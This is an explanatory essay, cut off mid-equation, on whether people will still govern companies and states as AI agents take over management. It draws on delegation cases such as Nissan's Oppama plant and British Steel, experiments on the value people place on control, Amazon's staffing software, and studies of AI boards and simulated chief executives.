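# Will people still govern themselves when machines can run companies and governments?

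## What it means for people to run an organisation

An organisation, such as a company or a government department, is a group of people who hold property together and follow rules about who may do what with it. Running one means deciding what it makes or does, whom it employs, where its money goes and what it gives up. People have always done this work with the help of tools. AI systems now do parts of it, and some businesspeople and researchers expect them to do most of it, including the chief executive's job. Whether people would still govern themselves then depends partly on the machines and partly on what running an organisation involves today, when the person at the top of a large one makes only a small share of its decisions.

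The remaining decisions are made through delegation, which means giving someone else the power to decide or act on one's behalf. The delegate receives a mandate, which is a task and the limits within which to carry it out. For example, a plant manager may have a mandate to cut costs but not to sell the plant.

### From shareholders to the factory floor

On 15 July 2025 Ivan Espinosa, chief executive of the Japanese carmaker Nissan, announced that the company would stop making cars at Oppama, its flagship factory south of Tokyo, in March 2028 and move production to a plant in southwestern Japan (Newsday, 2025). Espinosa had taken the job only that April. By May he had set out plans to cut 20,000 jobs and reduce the number of factories from 17 to 10 (*Nissan to Close Flagship Car Plant in Japan*, Transport Topics).

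He got the power to do this through a series of delegations. Shareholders, who own the company, elect a board of directors, which company law requires to oversee it. The board appoints the chief executive and other senior officers, sets policy and supervises their work. The legal text *Functions And Powers Of Directors* describes this as the traditional pattern. The executives delegate to heads of division, who delegate to plant managers, and eventually someone on the site works out what happens to each production line.

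Owning a company does not give shareholders the right to run it. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which covers the many American companies incorporated in that state, the board manages the corporation or directs those who do. The law textbook on Open Casebook notes that shareholders have no right to manage daily operations. They elect the board and vote on a few fundamental changes, such as a merger or an amendment to the company's charter. Closing one factory out of 17 is not a fundamental change, so shareholders do not vote on it. Japanese law differs in its details, but Nissan's shareholders also elect directors and leave decisions about factories to them.

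Oppama's workers are at the bottom of this chain. They may have a union and some protection under employment law, but unless they own shares, they can't vote for the people who have the power to close their factory.

### From voters to officials

The British state faced the same kind of decision in the same year. Jingye, the Chinese group that had owned British Steel since 2020, planned to close the company's two blast furnaces at Scunthorpe in Lincolnshire, Manx Radio reported. In March 2025 the government offered £500 million towards replacing them with electric arc furnaces, but Jingye did not accept, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government's intervention in British Steel's Scunthorpe site* (2026). In April ministers took control of the works to keep the furnaces running.

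Their power to do so had also come through a longer chain of delegation. *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*, a comparison of 17 West European countries, divides this chain into four stages: voters delegate to members of parliament, parliament to a prime minister and cabinet, the cabinet to individual ministers, and ministers to civil servants. In the Scunthorpe case, Parliament passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025, ministers used its powers, and officials went to the site to support the running of the furnaces and monitor spending.

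Ministers reported back to Parliament every four sitting weeks, under a commitment that the government repeated in the ministerial statement *British Steel* (2026), published by the UK Parliament. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending, found that the government had spent £377 million by the end of January 2026 on British Steel, which had 4,052 permanent employees. A second Act followed, and the company passed into public ownership on 16 July 2026, as UK Construction Media reported in *British Steel Taken into Public Ownership*.

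A voter who thinks this was a waste of money cannot dismiss the officials or the ministers, but can help to unseat the members of parliament who keep those ministers in office. Strøm (2000), in an earlier article with the same title as the 17-country comparison, counts ineffective accountability and a lack of transparency among the drawbacks of parliamentary government, but the voter still has indirect control.

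People govern themselves when those subject to decisions have an effective say in who makes them, and can reverse the decisions or replace the people responsible. They don't have to vote on everything, and can delegate through many levels as long as they can take the mandate back. The main difference between the two cases is that the British public governed itself, however clumsily, over Scunthorpe, while Oppama's workers had no such power over their plant. What influence those workers have over Nissan comes mostly from electing, as citizens, the parliament that writes Japan's company and labour law. If people lost control of the state, they would therefore lose much of their control over companies too.

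### The right to decide and control over the decision

A chain of delegation shows who may decide, but it is a poor guide to who actually does. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the recognised right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. Aghion and Tirole observe that shareholders have limited control over their board, the board may be under the sway of the top executives, and the executives often rubber-stamp the divisions' proposals. A country's president really controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions.

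Superiors can end up deferring to subordinates without anyone acting in bad faith. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but has little reason to when the subordinate knows far more about the matter and wants roughly the same result. Lack of time has the same effect. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors who take no interest in the annual report until they receive it, when they can do little except approve it.

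In *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More*, Vitalik Buterin (2014), a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, tried to define organisations that run on computer code. He found it surprisingly hard to distinguish a group that makes a decision from a group that controls all the information behind it, though he thought there was still a meaningful difference.

Espinosa had the formal authority to announce the closure of Oppama. Somebody also compared the plants, estimated what each would cost to keep and chose which figures senior management saw. An outsider cannot tell from the announcement alone whether Espinosa weighed those figures or merely accepted them. The gap between the right to decide and control over the decision is therefore old and exists wherever people delegate to other people, but delegating this kind of work to machines is new.

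### AI agents and automated organisations

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as email, payments and software. For example, an agent with the goal of finding a cheaper supplier might search the web, write to candidates, compare their answers and place an order. A chatbot that only drafts a letter to a supplier on request is not an agent in this sense. Users often state the goal in ordinary language, and developers supply tools such as a memory, a web browser and control of a computer, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also covers handing tasks to other agents, with little or no human oversight. An agent can therefore be in the middle of a chain of delegation, receiving a task from above and passing parts of it to other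 agents.

How much an agent can do is separate from how much it does unsupervised. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) contrasts an agent that can only operate a calculator, which may run in the background without supervision, with an agent that has many tools but may stop to ask its user for feedback. Developers design autonomy in this sense. Whoever lets an agent pay an invoice without asking has moved a little authority away from a person, even if no one thinks of it that way.

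Most companies that use AI today use it as a tool. A bank may use it to score loan applications, and an online shop may use it to recommend products. In *AI is the Strategy*, Bohnsack and de Wet (2025) call such firms "AI-augmented" because people still make the overarching decisions about what to sell and on what terms. They contrast these firms with one in which AI agents manage prices, stock, marketing and workflow from day to day, adjusting these as conditions change. The owners and leaders of such a firm would still set its broad goals and constraints, much as the passenger in a self-driving car chooses the destination.

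Their real-world example is Swan AI, an Israeli start-up that sells automated sales agents. In March 2025 its chief executive said that the three founders aimed to reach $30 million in annual recurring revenue without hiring anyone else, by having a network of more than twenty AI agents do the work. The product it sells finds potential customers, writes to them, follows up and books the meeting, but a human salesperson then takes over.

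The number of people an organisation employs is a bad guide to who runs it. *Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (2026) contains a more useful scheme, which separates the actor that carries out an activity from the actor that orchestrates the whole process. Either may be a person, a set of fixed rules or an AI agent. Suppose a delivery firm has a thousand human drivers, but an AI system sets their routes and hours and decides whom to hire. For most purposes, no person runs that firm, despite its large staff. Buterin had something similar in mind when he summed up one type of code-based organisation as "automation at the center, humans at the edges". Now suppose one woman at a design studio directs a hundred AI agents and checks every drawing. She runs the studio, even though its staff is close to the zero human employees that Daniel Miessler, a security specialist whom Lichtenberg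 (2026) profiled in *Fortune*, considers ideal for any company.

An automated organisation is one in which AI systems direct the work, allocating tasks and money and revising plans with little human involvement, whether people or machines carry out the tasks. Organisations can be automated to different degrees, and a firm could drift into automation. In *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history of the coming decades, managers at first monitor the automated parts of their companies closely, and later deal only with high-level decisions about how the parts fit together.

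BCG consultants call the extreme case an "AI-only firm", which has no human employees and an AI system as chief executive. They describe the topic, fairly, as "nascent and conceptual". The legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen went further in a 1986 thought experiment, which *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) retells. His Personless Corporation buys back all its shares, dismisses its staff and transfers every management power to computers. It can still own property and enforce its contracts, and Dan-Cohen argued that its legal status would hardly change. Unlike an ordinary automated company, it has no human owners who could in principle stop it.

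### Three questions

People who hope or fear that "humans will stay in charge" may have any of three questions in mind. Does a person hold the top post? Do that person's choices decide what happens? Can the people affected hold the decision-maker to account, by demanding reasons and, if the reasons are bad, reversing the decision or removing whoever made it? Four cases show how much the answers to these questions can differ.

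| Case | Does a person hold the top post? | Do that person's choices decide what happens? | Can the people affected call the decision-maker to account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constitutional monarch | Yes | No; elected ministers decide and the monarch signs | Yes; voters can turn the ministers out |
| A dictator | Yes | Largely | No |
| A workers' cooperative with a hired manager | Yes | Yes, within the mandate from the members | Yes, as far as the members go; they can dismiss the manager |
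| A company whose chief executive signs whatever the software proposes | Yes | No | Doubtful; the board can dismiss the chief executive, but the same proposals will keep coming |

The answer in the first column is the same in every case, so it doesn't help tell the cases apart. The monarch and the signing chief executive even look alike, since both sign papers prepared elsewhere. But the monarch's papers come from a government that a parliament can bring down, while the chief executive's come from software. The board may be free to switch that software off, but it can sensibly overrule it only if someone at the company still knows enough to recognise a bad proposal.

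The cooperative's members, by contrast, have handed over the daily running of the business but still govern themselves, because they set the mandate and can withdraw it. Suppose they replaced their manager with an AI agent. No person would then hold the top post, but the members might keep their control if they could follow what the agent was doing, overrule it and replace it, though it is far from certain that they could. So neither a "yes" nor a "no" to the first question settles the third.

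A common reply to the prospect of automated companies and governments is that people want power, so they will keep it. If that is right, it answers the first question, whether a person will hold the top post, because someone will always want the post and take it. It answers the second, whether that person has real authority, only if wanting to decide is enough to secure that authority, and the chief executive who signs everything may want to decide as much as anyone. It does not answer the third, whether people govern themselves, because dictators want power and often keep it for decades, and the people they rule do not govern themselves.

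## The argument that people will always seek to lead

Yann LeCun made a version of this argument at Nvidia's GTC conference, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. He said AI might at some point replace people, but he did not think people would "go for this". He expected them to be the bosses of future AI systems, including superintelligent ones far more capable than any person. Windows Central's *Meta's Chief AI scientist says "AI is not replacing people"* quotes him as expecting "a staff of superintelligent, beautiful people kind of working for us". Entrepreneur took him to mean that humans would never allow AI to gain the upper hand.

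LeCun argued in a social media post, covered by The Decoder, that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with dominance. The smartest person in a company does not automatically become its boss. An urge to dominate pushes people into hierarchies, he argued, and some people have more of it than others. On this view, a machine could be much smarter than its owner and still have no interest in the owner's job.

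These remarks are fragments of an argument, and anyone who wants to test it has to reconstruct the rest. With the gaps filled in, it runs roughly as follows:

1. People want to lead and to control resources.
2. They will go on wanting this even when machines would do the job better.
3. Those who hold power can refuse to give it up.
4. Therefore people will stay at the top.

LeCun might not accept every line of this reconstruction. It also leaves out the separate dispute over whether AI systems would ever seek power for themselves. Even if he is right that they would not, the argument can fail, because people might hand over leadership to machines that never tried to take it.

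In Brunswick Review's *Will AI CEOs Replace Humans?*, consultants at the advisory firm Brunswick reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They argue that leadership will stay human because it takes a body, a sense of humour and a willingness to act on a hunch. If so, machines would never be better at the whole job, and nobody would find out whether people would still want to lead if machines were. But the essay concedes that AI agents will probably make faster and better decisions than human leaders. A person would then inspire the staff while software decided what the staff should do, and it is doubtful that the person would really be in charge.

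### What people will pay for control

Many people compete for top jobs, but those jobs also bring money and status, so the competition alone does not show that anyone values control for its own sake. Economists have tried to separate these motives by designing games in which keeping control costs money.

Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, based their game on Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority. Their 504 subjects were mostly students in Zurich. Each pair had a boss and an assistant, though the instructions called them only participants A and B, and had to select one of 36 cards. One card lay face up and paid both players a little. Of the 35 face-down cards, one was best for the boss, one was best for the assistant and the other 33 paid nothing. Each player could pay for a chance to see the value of every card, and paying more raised that chance.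 The boss started with the right to choose the card, while the assistant could only recommend one. Before the search began, the boss could give that right to the assistant for the rest of the round.

In two of the game's four main versions, bosses stood to earn more by giving the assistant the right to choose. The boss earned 40 points from his own best card and 35 from the assistant's best card, so he lost little if the assistant chose, and an assistant with the right to choose had good reason to search hard. A boss who cared only about money would have delegated every time, but bosses delegated 35.5% of the time in one version and 42.7% in the other. Those who delegated earned about 30% more than those who kept control in the first version and about 45% more in the second.

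Bad guesses about the assistants explain only part of this. The experimenters asked bosses how hard they expected the assistant to search, and used the answers to calculate each boss's expected earnings. Among the cases where bosses kept control, they could have expected to earn more by delegating in 68% of cases in one version and 92% in the other. Practice did not eliminate the habit either. When Fehr and colleagues ran a version with 50 rounds instead of ten and a larger reward for delegating, bosses still gave up control only 56.5% of the time in the second half.

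Two other experiments support this view. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) first found the terms on which each subject was only just willing to hand over a decision. Each subject then put a price on two gambles that involved no decision, one with the possible winnings from keeping the decision and the other with those from handing it over. The two prices should have matched if subjects placed no value on control itself. The large majority of subjects valued the right to decide beyond what it earned them.

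In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) let participants bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Based on participants' own estimates of the odds, people interested only in money would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time. The participants did so 64.9% of the time, which cost the average participant between 8% and 15% of expected earnings. A working-paper version used a stricter comparison, with people who judged the odds accurately. Overconfidence explained some of the difference, but only a wish for control could explain 34% of it.

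So people do pay for control, at least when the stakes are small. Players in Fehr's main game earned an average of 33.5 Swiss francs per session, and someone who gives up a few francs to keep control of a card game might not give up millions to keep control of a company. Or they might want control of the company more, because there is much more to control.

It is less clear that these people want to lead. People who bet on their own quiz answers aren't leading anyone. *The Lure of Authority* comes closer to testing a desire to lead, since the boss's choice determines what both players earn, but a boss might want to keep that choice without caring about having power over the assistant. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) used experiments in France and Japan to try to separate a desire for power from a desire for independence from others and a desire for self-reliance.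 Subjects in both countries put a significant value on control, and the only motive that significantly explained it was self-reliance, or wanting to do the thing themselves.

*Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), by the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, draws on ethnographers' accounts of foraging bands and small tribal societies, whose members often restrained anyone who tried to give orders. They mocked or ignored the would-be leader, moved away and, in extreme cases, killed him. Boehm thought the urge to dominate was always present in these groups, but that people disliked being dominated enough to unite against anyone who acted on it. The bands that ethnographers visited are a small and late sample of how foragers have lived, but they show that the wish not to have a boss is different from the wish to be one, and can be stronger.

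A defender of the argument can answer that it does not require everyone to want to lead. One ambitious person is enough to fill a top post, and LeCun himself says that the urge to dominate varies. This is a good answer, and history has many examples of people who sought power. But it changes the claim that people will stay at the top into a claim about the few who most want to be there.

### Handing decisions to something better

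The bosses in Fehr's game kept control even though they would have done better by letting someone else choose. This is some evidence that people want to decide even when others would decide better, but the details also suggest when that wish might fade.

The bosses seem to have disliked being overruled. Some gave up the right to choose but searched anyway, found the card they wanted and then saw the assistant pick another. They were less likely to delegate in the next round than bosses who had searched and found nothing, even though the assistant's card paid both groups the same. The experimenters also ran a version in which a boss who delegated never learned what was under the cards, and so could not be overruled. Bosses delegated more often in that version than in one where delegation was more profitable but the assistant could overrule them. Fehr and colleagues suggest regret as one explanation,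 because a boss who knows which card he would have picked can blame himself for giving up the choice.

If people behave the same way outside the laboratory, they will find it easier to hand over decisions on which they have no opinion. A chief executive who has visited all 17 of a carmaker's factories and has a firm opinion about which to close will resent software that closes a different one. But if the comparison involves more suppliers, forecasts and currencies than anyone can keep in mind, and the executive has formed no opinion as a result, there is no choice for the software to overrule. As machines get better at such work, executives will more often have no opinion of their own. The experiment did not test this, and executives may form strong opinions about things they do not understand, but the possibility is a reason to doubt that the reluctance seen in the card game would extend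 to machines that can take far more into account than their users can.

Some people would pay to avoid making a choice. In *Choosing (not) to choose* (2026), Freundt, Herz and Kopp ran online experiments with 1,422 people. They first offered each person ten choices between two lotteries, adjusting one lottery each time, to find a pair the person liked equally. The person then said how much they would pay to choose between those two rather than let someone else choose for them. Because the person valued both lotteries equally, this amount measured how much they valued choosing itself. Of the participants, 53.8% would pay to choose, 27.1% would pay to have someone else decide, and 19.1% would not pay either way. On average, those who wanted to choose would give up 14% of the lottery's expected value to do so, and those who wanted someone else to decide would give up 9%.

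Freundt and colleagues also ran a version in which the other decider was a coin toss instead of a person. The average amount people would pay to choose for themselves fell by half, although 46.7% would still pay something. People seem to object partly to another person deciding for them. This fits Boehm's bands better than it fits the French and Japanese results, in which a desire for independence from others did not matter significantly, and the disagreement remains unresolved. If people resist other people's decisions more than those of a device, the instinct that protected foragers from bullies might give weaker protection against software. But a coin is a poor stand-in for an AI system. People might give way more readily to a system that had been right for years, or they might come to see it as they would another person telling them what to do.

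People would also rather not be seen to make some decisions. In a 2012 experiment on shifting blame, Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher let one player either choose between a fair and a selfish division of money or pass the choice to another player. When the players who lost out could punish, they mainly punished whoever had made the selfish choice, so passing it on gave the first player some protection. An executive who has to dismiss 20,000 people might welcome a system that draws up the list. People may still blame the executive, since they can't punish software in the same way, but someone can hand over a decision hoping to escape blame and learn only later that it didn't work.

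In an edX survey of 500 chief executives, 49% agreed that AI could completely replace most or all of their role, according to Brunswick Review. This counts against the idea that chief executives all consider themselves irreplaceable. But it is weak evidence about what they will do, because an executive who thinks a machine could do the job may still intend to keep it. EdX also sells online courses, so it has a commercial interest in people believing that their skills are going out of date.

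A few founders want to go further. The Swedish outlet Dagens PS reported that Skyfall AI, a start-up, plans to buy a small software or e-commerce company for up to a million dollars and make an AI system its chief executive. The system would gradually take over pricing, marketing, customer service, finance and operations, with the goal of doubling revenue within six months. Skyfall's technical chief, Kaheer Suleman, still thinks that people should always remain responsible to some extent. The founders have already set the company's goal and would own it, but they would give up managing it. A person can therefore want to control resources without wanting to lead, a distinction missing from the argument.

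Amazon's warehouse managers are the best recent example against this argument. Amazon has been testing a tool called Full Facility Load Balancing, which rechecks staffing about every three minutes and flags workers to move from overstaffed areas to busier ones. Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026), which summarises Business Insider's reporting, cites projections in internal documents that the tool could save nearly 7 million hours of labour and $193 million a year. Amazon disputes those figures and says that managers stay in charge.

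Many managers rejected the recommendations. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, which also relies on Business Insider, describes managers repeatedly overriding Amazon's labour-management software, finding loopholes to add staff hours and asking their superiors to turn off the staffing controls. They complained that the software moved workers away from areas that urgently needed them. According to Dagens PS, one manager wrote that the system could not distinguish between a big, fast worker and an older, smaller colleague when it assigned tasks. Amazon replied that the complaints came from a few managers early in the test and do not reflect how the system works today.

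The episode shows that people with a little authority will fight for it, but the managers were resisting software they believed was worse than they were. The argument depends on people resisting software they know is better. It was also hard to settle who was right, because the constant overrides seemed to keep the system from working properly.

LeCun's side can reasonably answer that people may never admit that a machine is better, because overconfidence led many of the quiz players to back themselves against the odds, and a manager can always find an older, smaller colleague whom the software misjudged. If they never do, people would still want to lead after almost any improvement in the machines, though managers might not be able to act on that wish.

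### Refusing to let go

Amazon's warehouse managers may soon lose the ability to override its staffing software. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026) reports that the company concluded that recommendations alone would not change managers' behaviour, and that its plans named "hard enforcement" as the goal for 2026.

In the spring of 2019, BloombergQuint reported, Amazon executives told the managers of a warehouse known as BFI4 to rely on a program called AutoFlow, which issued new recommendations every 15 minutes. Managers could override it if they saw something go wrong, but they were mostly told to leave it alone. The head of the shipping department complied, though he thought his team would have done better than the software and called the policy "a really hard pill to swallow". MIT Technology Review's *Amazon's automation goes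 white collar* reports that software also took over ordering stock in Amazon's retail offices, and later some negotiations with big brands, and that many of the staff there left or found other work in the company.

All these people wanted to keep control, or at least did not want to lose it, but that did not help them much. A defender of the argument can reply that they lost control to other people. Amazon's executives decided what the warehouse managers could override, so humans were still in charge, and the executives had arguably gained more control because software had replaced managers who would argue with them.

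People who want to lead can still lose power, because almost everyone in an organisation has someone above them. A warehouse manager's superiors could narrow the manager's mandate. If a rival company does better with a machine in charge, shareholders may press for one too, however much the chief executive enjoys the job. The claim is close to true for people who can refuse because they have nobody above them, such as a founder who holds most of the votes in a company or a dictator with a loyal army.

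Even people who seek to lead can only refuse what they notice. Nobody is likely to ask a founder to sign away the company all at once. Instead, the founder lets an AI agent pay small invoices without asking, then larger ones, then choose the suppliers, and finds each step convenient. In Fehr's game, bosses who gave up the right to choose most commonly stopped searching altogether. That was a mistake, because a little searching cost almost nothing and could still help. It would be a worse mistake in a company, because a founder who has stopped looking can't know when to take a decision back.

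The wish for control may also be rather easy to satisfy. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2016 that people were unwilling to use algorithms that predicted outcomes far better than they did, unless they could slightly adjust the predictions. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites this finding as a sign that people want authorship of what happens to them. The finding supports the claim that people will still want control when machines perform better, but it also suggests that they may settle for very little. A chief executive who could adjust the software's plan by only a few per cent might feel fully in charge, while having little more control than one who signs whatever it proposes.

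LeCun would probably find this too gloomy. He likes working with people who are smarter than he is, and many good managers do. They cannot follow everything their engineers or lawyers do, but they can set the goal, ask for a second opinion and say no. Even a small influence is worth having if it includes the power to say no. He is right that a boss need not be smarter than the staff. But these managers can usually find out eventually whether the bridge stood up or the lawsuit succeeded, and they can hire a rival expert with different interests. A boss with no independent way to check is likely to end up approving whatever the staff propose, as in Aghion and Tirole's examples. The comparison with clever staff therefore holds only as long as people can judge what their AI staff produce.

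### Which people stay at the top

The meaning of "people" changes during the argument. In the experiments, students and internet users paid to keep control, but only a small number of owners and rulers can refuse to give up power. If the argument succeeds, it shows that some of these owners and rulers will keep their positions, which could happen even if all the students and internet users lost any say over how they live.

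The wish to hold on to power can itself threaten self-government. Fehr and colleagues say the motives they found strengthen the case for term limits, because politicians may otherwise try to stay in office longer than is good for the country. Democracies have long guarded against this risk instead of relying on leaders' wish to lead as a safeguard, and many of their constitutional rules exist to remove leaders who would prefer to stay.

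The most hopeful answer draws on Boehm, whose evidence suggests that the wish not to be dominated is widespread. If it is, most people may well resist when a few try to rule them with machines. But the members of a foraging band could restrain a bully because they outnumbered him, could walk away, and hunted the food he ate. A ruler whose machines did most of the work would depend far less on anyone's cooperation.

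## What boards and executives do and what a machine could take over

The jobs of chief executive and director are each made up of separate tasks. A machine could take over some of these tasks and leave the rest to people, depending on what each task requires.

### Proposing decisions and checking them

The economists Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen suggested in 1983 that a business decision has four steps. They called proposing a decision and carrying it out "decision management", and approving it and checking the results "decision control". In a large company, executives do most of the management and the board does most of the control. If a carmaker wants to close a plant, for example, managers compare the sites and draw up a plan, the board approves it or sends it back, managers shut down the lines, and the board later checks whether the closure saved as much as planned. Without this separation,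 the people spending the shareholders' money would also approve and judge their own decisions.

Directors also give advice and sometimes mediate disputes. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) cites evidence that boards mediate between different kinds of shareholder and, in start-ups, between investors and executives. The table divides the work of directors and executives into seven functions.

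| Function | Managing or controlling? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Mostly managing, though directors need information too | Skill |
| Choosing a strategy | Managing, until the board votes on it | Skill, and a purpose for the strategy to serve |
| Approving and monitoring | Controlling | Skill and independence from the managers; for a formal vote, a director whom the law recognises |
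| Hiring and dismissing executives | Controlling | Skill at judging people, and the legal power to dismiss them |
| Settling conflicts among owners | Controlling | Someone whom both sides trust |
| Representing the company | Managing | Legal authority to sign, and often a person whom the other side trusts |
| Answering for failure | Goes with both | Someone whom others can punish |

A better machine can supply skill, which is most of what the first few functions need. It can't give itself legal authority, because legislators decide who may sit on a board, and many countries still require human directors. More skill also wouldn't let it answer for failure, because only someone with something to lose can do that.

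It is harder to say whether a machine could take over the board's role in conflicts among owners. Suppose a founder with 60% of the shares wants the company to buy a building from him at a generous price. The other owners want directors who will refuse. A machine might well be fairer than the founder's friends on the board, but the other owners would want to know who had set it up.

Handing over several functions at once can also undo the separation that Fama and Jensen described. If executives use an AI system to draw up the plan for closing a plant and directors use the same system to check it, any underestimate the system makes of demand for the cars will affect both the plan and the check.

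### From assistant to director

The German legal scholar Florian Möslein, in *Robots in the Boardroom*, divides the use of AI into three stages according to who has the right to decide. With assisted AI, the machine carries out specific tasks and people make all the decisions. With augmented AI, people and machines share the right to decide and learn from each other. With autonomous AI, the machine makes every decision, either because people have come to trust it or because the decisions come too fast or involve too much data for people to handle. Möslein says the stages form a continuum.

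The scale measures formal authority, so a company whose directors always follow an AI system's advice would still be at the first stage.

Company law lets directors delegate tasks to other people, and Möslein argues by analogy that they may also let machines decide some matters. But they must choose the system carefully, supervise it and understand at least in outline how it works. They must also keep the core of their job, which Swiss legal materials define as developing the company's strategic goals, deciding on the means to reach them and checking that the company pursues them. The law might also push directors towards using AI, because it requires them to inform themselves before they decide. Möslein thinks that once most boards consult such systems, a court might find it unreasonable not to.

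*Aye, robot* (Stern, 2026) describes four ways AI can help a human board, according to Stanislav Shekshnia of the business school INSEAD. It can summarise the long board papers that directors may not have time to read. It can work out alternatives when management has proposed only one option. It can follow the discussion and point out when one director has talked for too long or everyone has wandered off the subject. It can also take part almost as a member, with a voice and the right to ask to speak at any time.

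A few organisations have gone further, or said they have. In 2014 the press reported that Deep Knowledge Ventures, an investment firm in Hong Kong, had given an algorithm called Vital a seat on its board and a vote on investments. Vital was never legally a director, and the firm's human directors treated it as an observer. One of the firm's collaborators admitted that it was not yet really AI. In October 2025 Kazakhstan's national wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced the appointment of an AI system called SKAI, which the abstract of *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* describes as a voting director. One vote among several seldom decides anything, but a member that has read every page of the board papers could still sway colleagues who have not.

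A mixed board of this kind keeps some human directors. The more radical form would replace all of them with one system, a step towards what the legal scholars John Armour and Horst Eidenmüller call "self-driving corporations". Möslein expects machines to be less likely than people to divert a company's money or opportunities to themselves, so rules on directors' conflicts of interest would matter less. But a board has several members partly so that they can catch each other's mistakes. A single system would have no other directors to catch its mistakes, and several copies of it would probably make many of the same ones.

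### Simulated chief executives and boards

Researchers have tested the skilled part of these jobs mainly in games. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024) describes an early one, which 344 students from Central and South Asian universities and senior executives at a South Asian bank played between February and July 2024. Each player ran a car company in a simplified version of the American market. Each round stood for a year and offered more than 500,000 possible combinations of decisions. Players aimed to raise the company's market value for as long as possible before a virtual board fired them.

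The researchers then gave the game to GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, and compared its results with those of the two best students and two executives. GPT-4o did better on nearly every measure. The Lowdown Blog's *Can Gen AI Really Outperform Human CEOs* (2024), a reprint of the researchers' *Harvard Business Review* article, reports that GPT-4o designed appealing products, kept costs down and overtook the best student's market share and profits three rounds ahead.

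The virtual board nevertheless fired GPT-4o sooner than it fired the students. The game included sudden shocks, such as a collapse in demand during the Covid-19 pandemic. The best students had prepared for trouble by holding little stock and avoiding rigid contracts, while GPT-4o had pursued growth aggressively. The bank executives made the same mistake and were also fired early, so the weakness was not unique to machines.

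Four people are too few for a firm comparison, and bankers may not be the best people to run a car company. Hamza Mudassir, one of the researchers, also founded the start-up that made the game and is developing related tools for companies. GPT-4o is now several generations old, so the result is mostly of historical interest. The gap between the two kinds of score is still useful, because a board that looked only at market share and profit would have been very happy with GPT-4o until the shock came.

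*Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* (Yakubovich, Shekshnia and colleagues, 2025) compared six boards of human executives with one board of AI chatbots. All seven received the same agenda and discussed the same business case. The chatbots followed normal board procedure and talked among themselves without human help. Stern reports that independent experts and AI assessors then judged each meeting on eight points: the quality of the decision, whether the company could carry it out, collective learning, participation, use of facts, fairness of the process, depth of discussion, and the chair's performance.

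The AI board did better on almost all of them. The assessors found that the human boards went back and forth over options, set few concrete targets and made little use of the papers they had received beforehand. The AI board quoted figures from those papers, noticed inconsistencies in them and ended with clear next steps. It was weak on the informal and personal parts of a board's work, such as building trust.

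Most of these criteria measure things that chatbots do well. A transcript can show whether a director cited the right figure, but no company carried out the decisions, so nobody knows which would have made money. The experiment used only one AI board and one case, so it is also hard to tell how much of the result was luck. AI assessors may favor the kind of prose that AI systems produce, although the human experts reached similar verdicts on the quality of the decisions. The experiment is stronger evidence that human boards hold poor meetings than that machines should hold them instead. The researchers concluded that AI boards would not replace human ones but could help them rehearse discussions and find blind spots.

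Mudassir's team later had four language models debate each other and compared the results with those of human groups, as he explained in INSEAD Knowledge's *When Machines Argue*. On a case about rescuing a brewery, the models produced four times as much in 10 minutes as MBA students did in 45, including financial models and a supply-chain analysis that nobody had asked for. Quantity is a poor measure of strategy, though, and the second case, on harassment at work, was more revealing. The humans in that case were experienced heads of human resources. The models did about as well as the British HR head but worse than those from Pakistan, Bangladesh and the Middle East, who knew things about local companies that were missing from the models' training data. Hiring and dismissing people often depends on such local knowledge.

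A forecasting contest described in NYU Stern's *Can AI Outperform Humans at Strategic Decision-Making?* avoids one of these weaknesses. Aticus Peterson and two colleagues asked frontier AI models and experienced people to predict which new ventures would succeed. Nobody knew the outcomes at the time, so the models couldn't have learned them in training, and the forecasts were scored against actual results rather than by assessors. The models did significantly better than the people. The contest partly addresses a concern Stadler and Reeves raised in *When AI Gets a Board Seat* (2025), that all the studies they knew of took place in artificial laboratory conditions. But forecasting is only one of a chief executive's tasks. Trials with real money matter because someone also has to act on the forecast, deal with suppliers and notice when things go wrong.

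### What the chief executive tells the board

Even if AI becomes a good adviser to chief executives, a board will still have to find out whether its chief executive is any good, and much of what the board knows comes from her. Ferreira and Li's paper contains a mathematical model of this problem.

The model has two periods. In the first, the chief executive makes an effort to find a possible deal and then assesses it. Nobody, including her, knows how difficult the deal is or how able she is. Without AI, she gets the assessment right half the time. She checks her answer, and if it is wrong she can ask the board for help. The directors can solve any problem, but helping her takes time away from their routine duties, which ruins the result with probability η.

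A chief executive who asks her board for help risks losing her job. Only a chief executive who has failed needs help, so the board can infer from her request that she is probably below average. Her chance of solving the next problem alone is one in three, compared with one in two for a newcomer, so a tough board will replace her. If she says nothing, the board never hears about the deal and keeps her.

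Shareholders want her to speak up, so they may choose a board that is partly on her side. Let π be the probability that the board proves tough enough to dismiss her, *w* her bonus if the deal succeeds, and *B* what keeping her job is worth to her. After a failure she asks for help only if

(1 − η)*w* + (1 − π)*B* ≥ *B*

The left side is what she can expect if she asks, a chance of the bonus and a chance of keeping her job. The right side is what she gets by keeping quiet, the job without the bonus. So π can be no higher than (1 − η)*w*/*B*, and a board any tougher than that stops hearing bad news.

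Now give her an AI system that she can consult privately and at almost no cost. It solves a problem that has defeated her with probability κ. Keeping quiet has become more attractive, and the condition changes to

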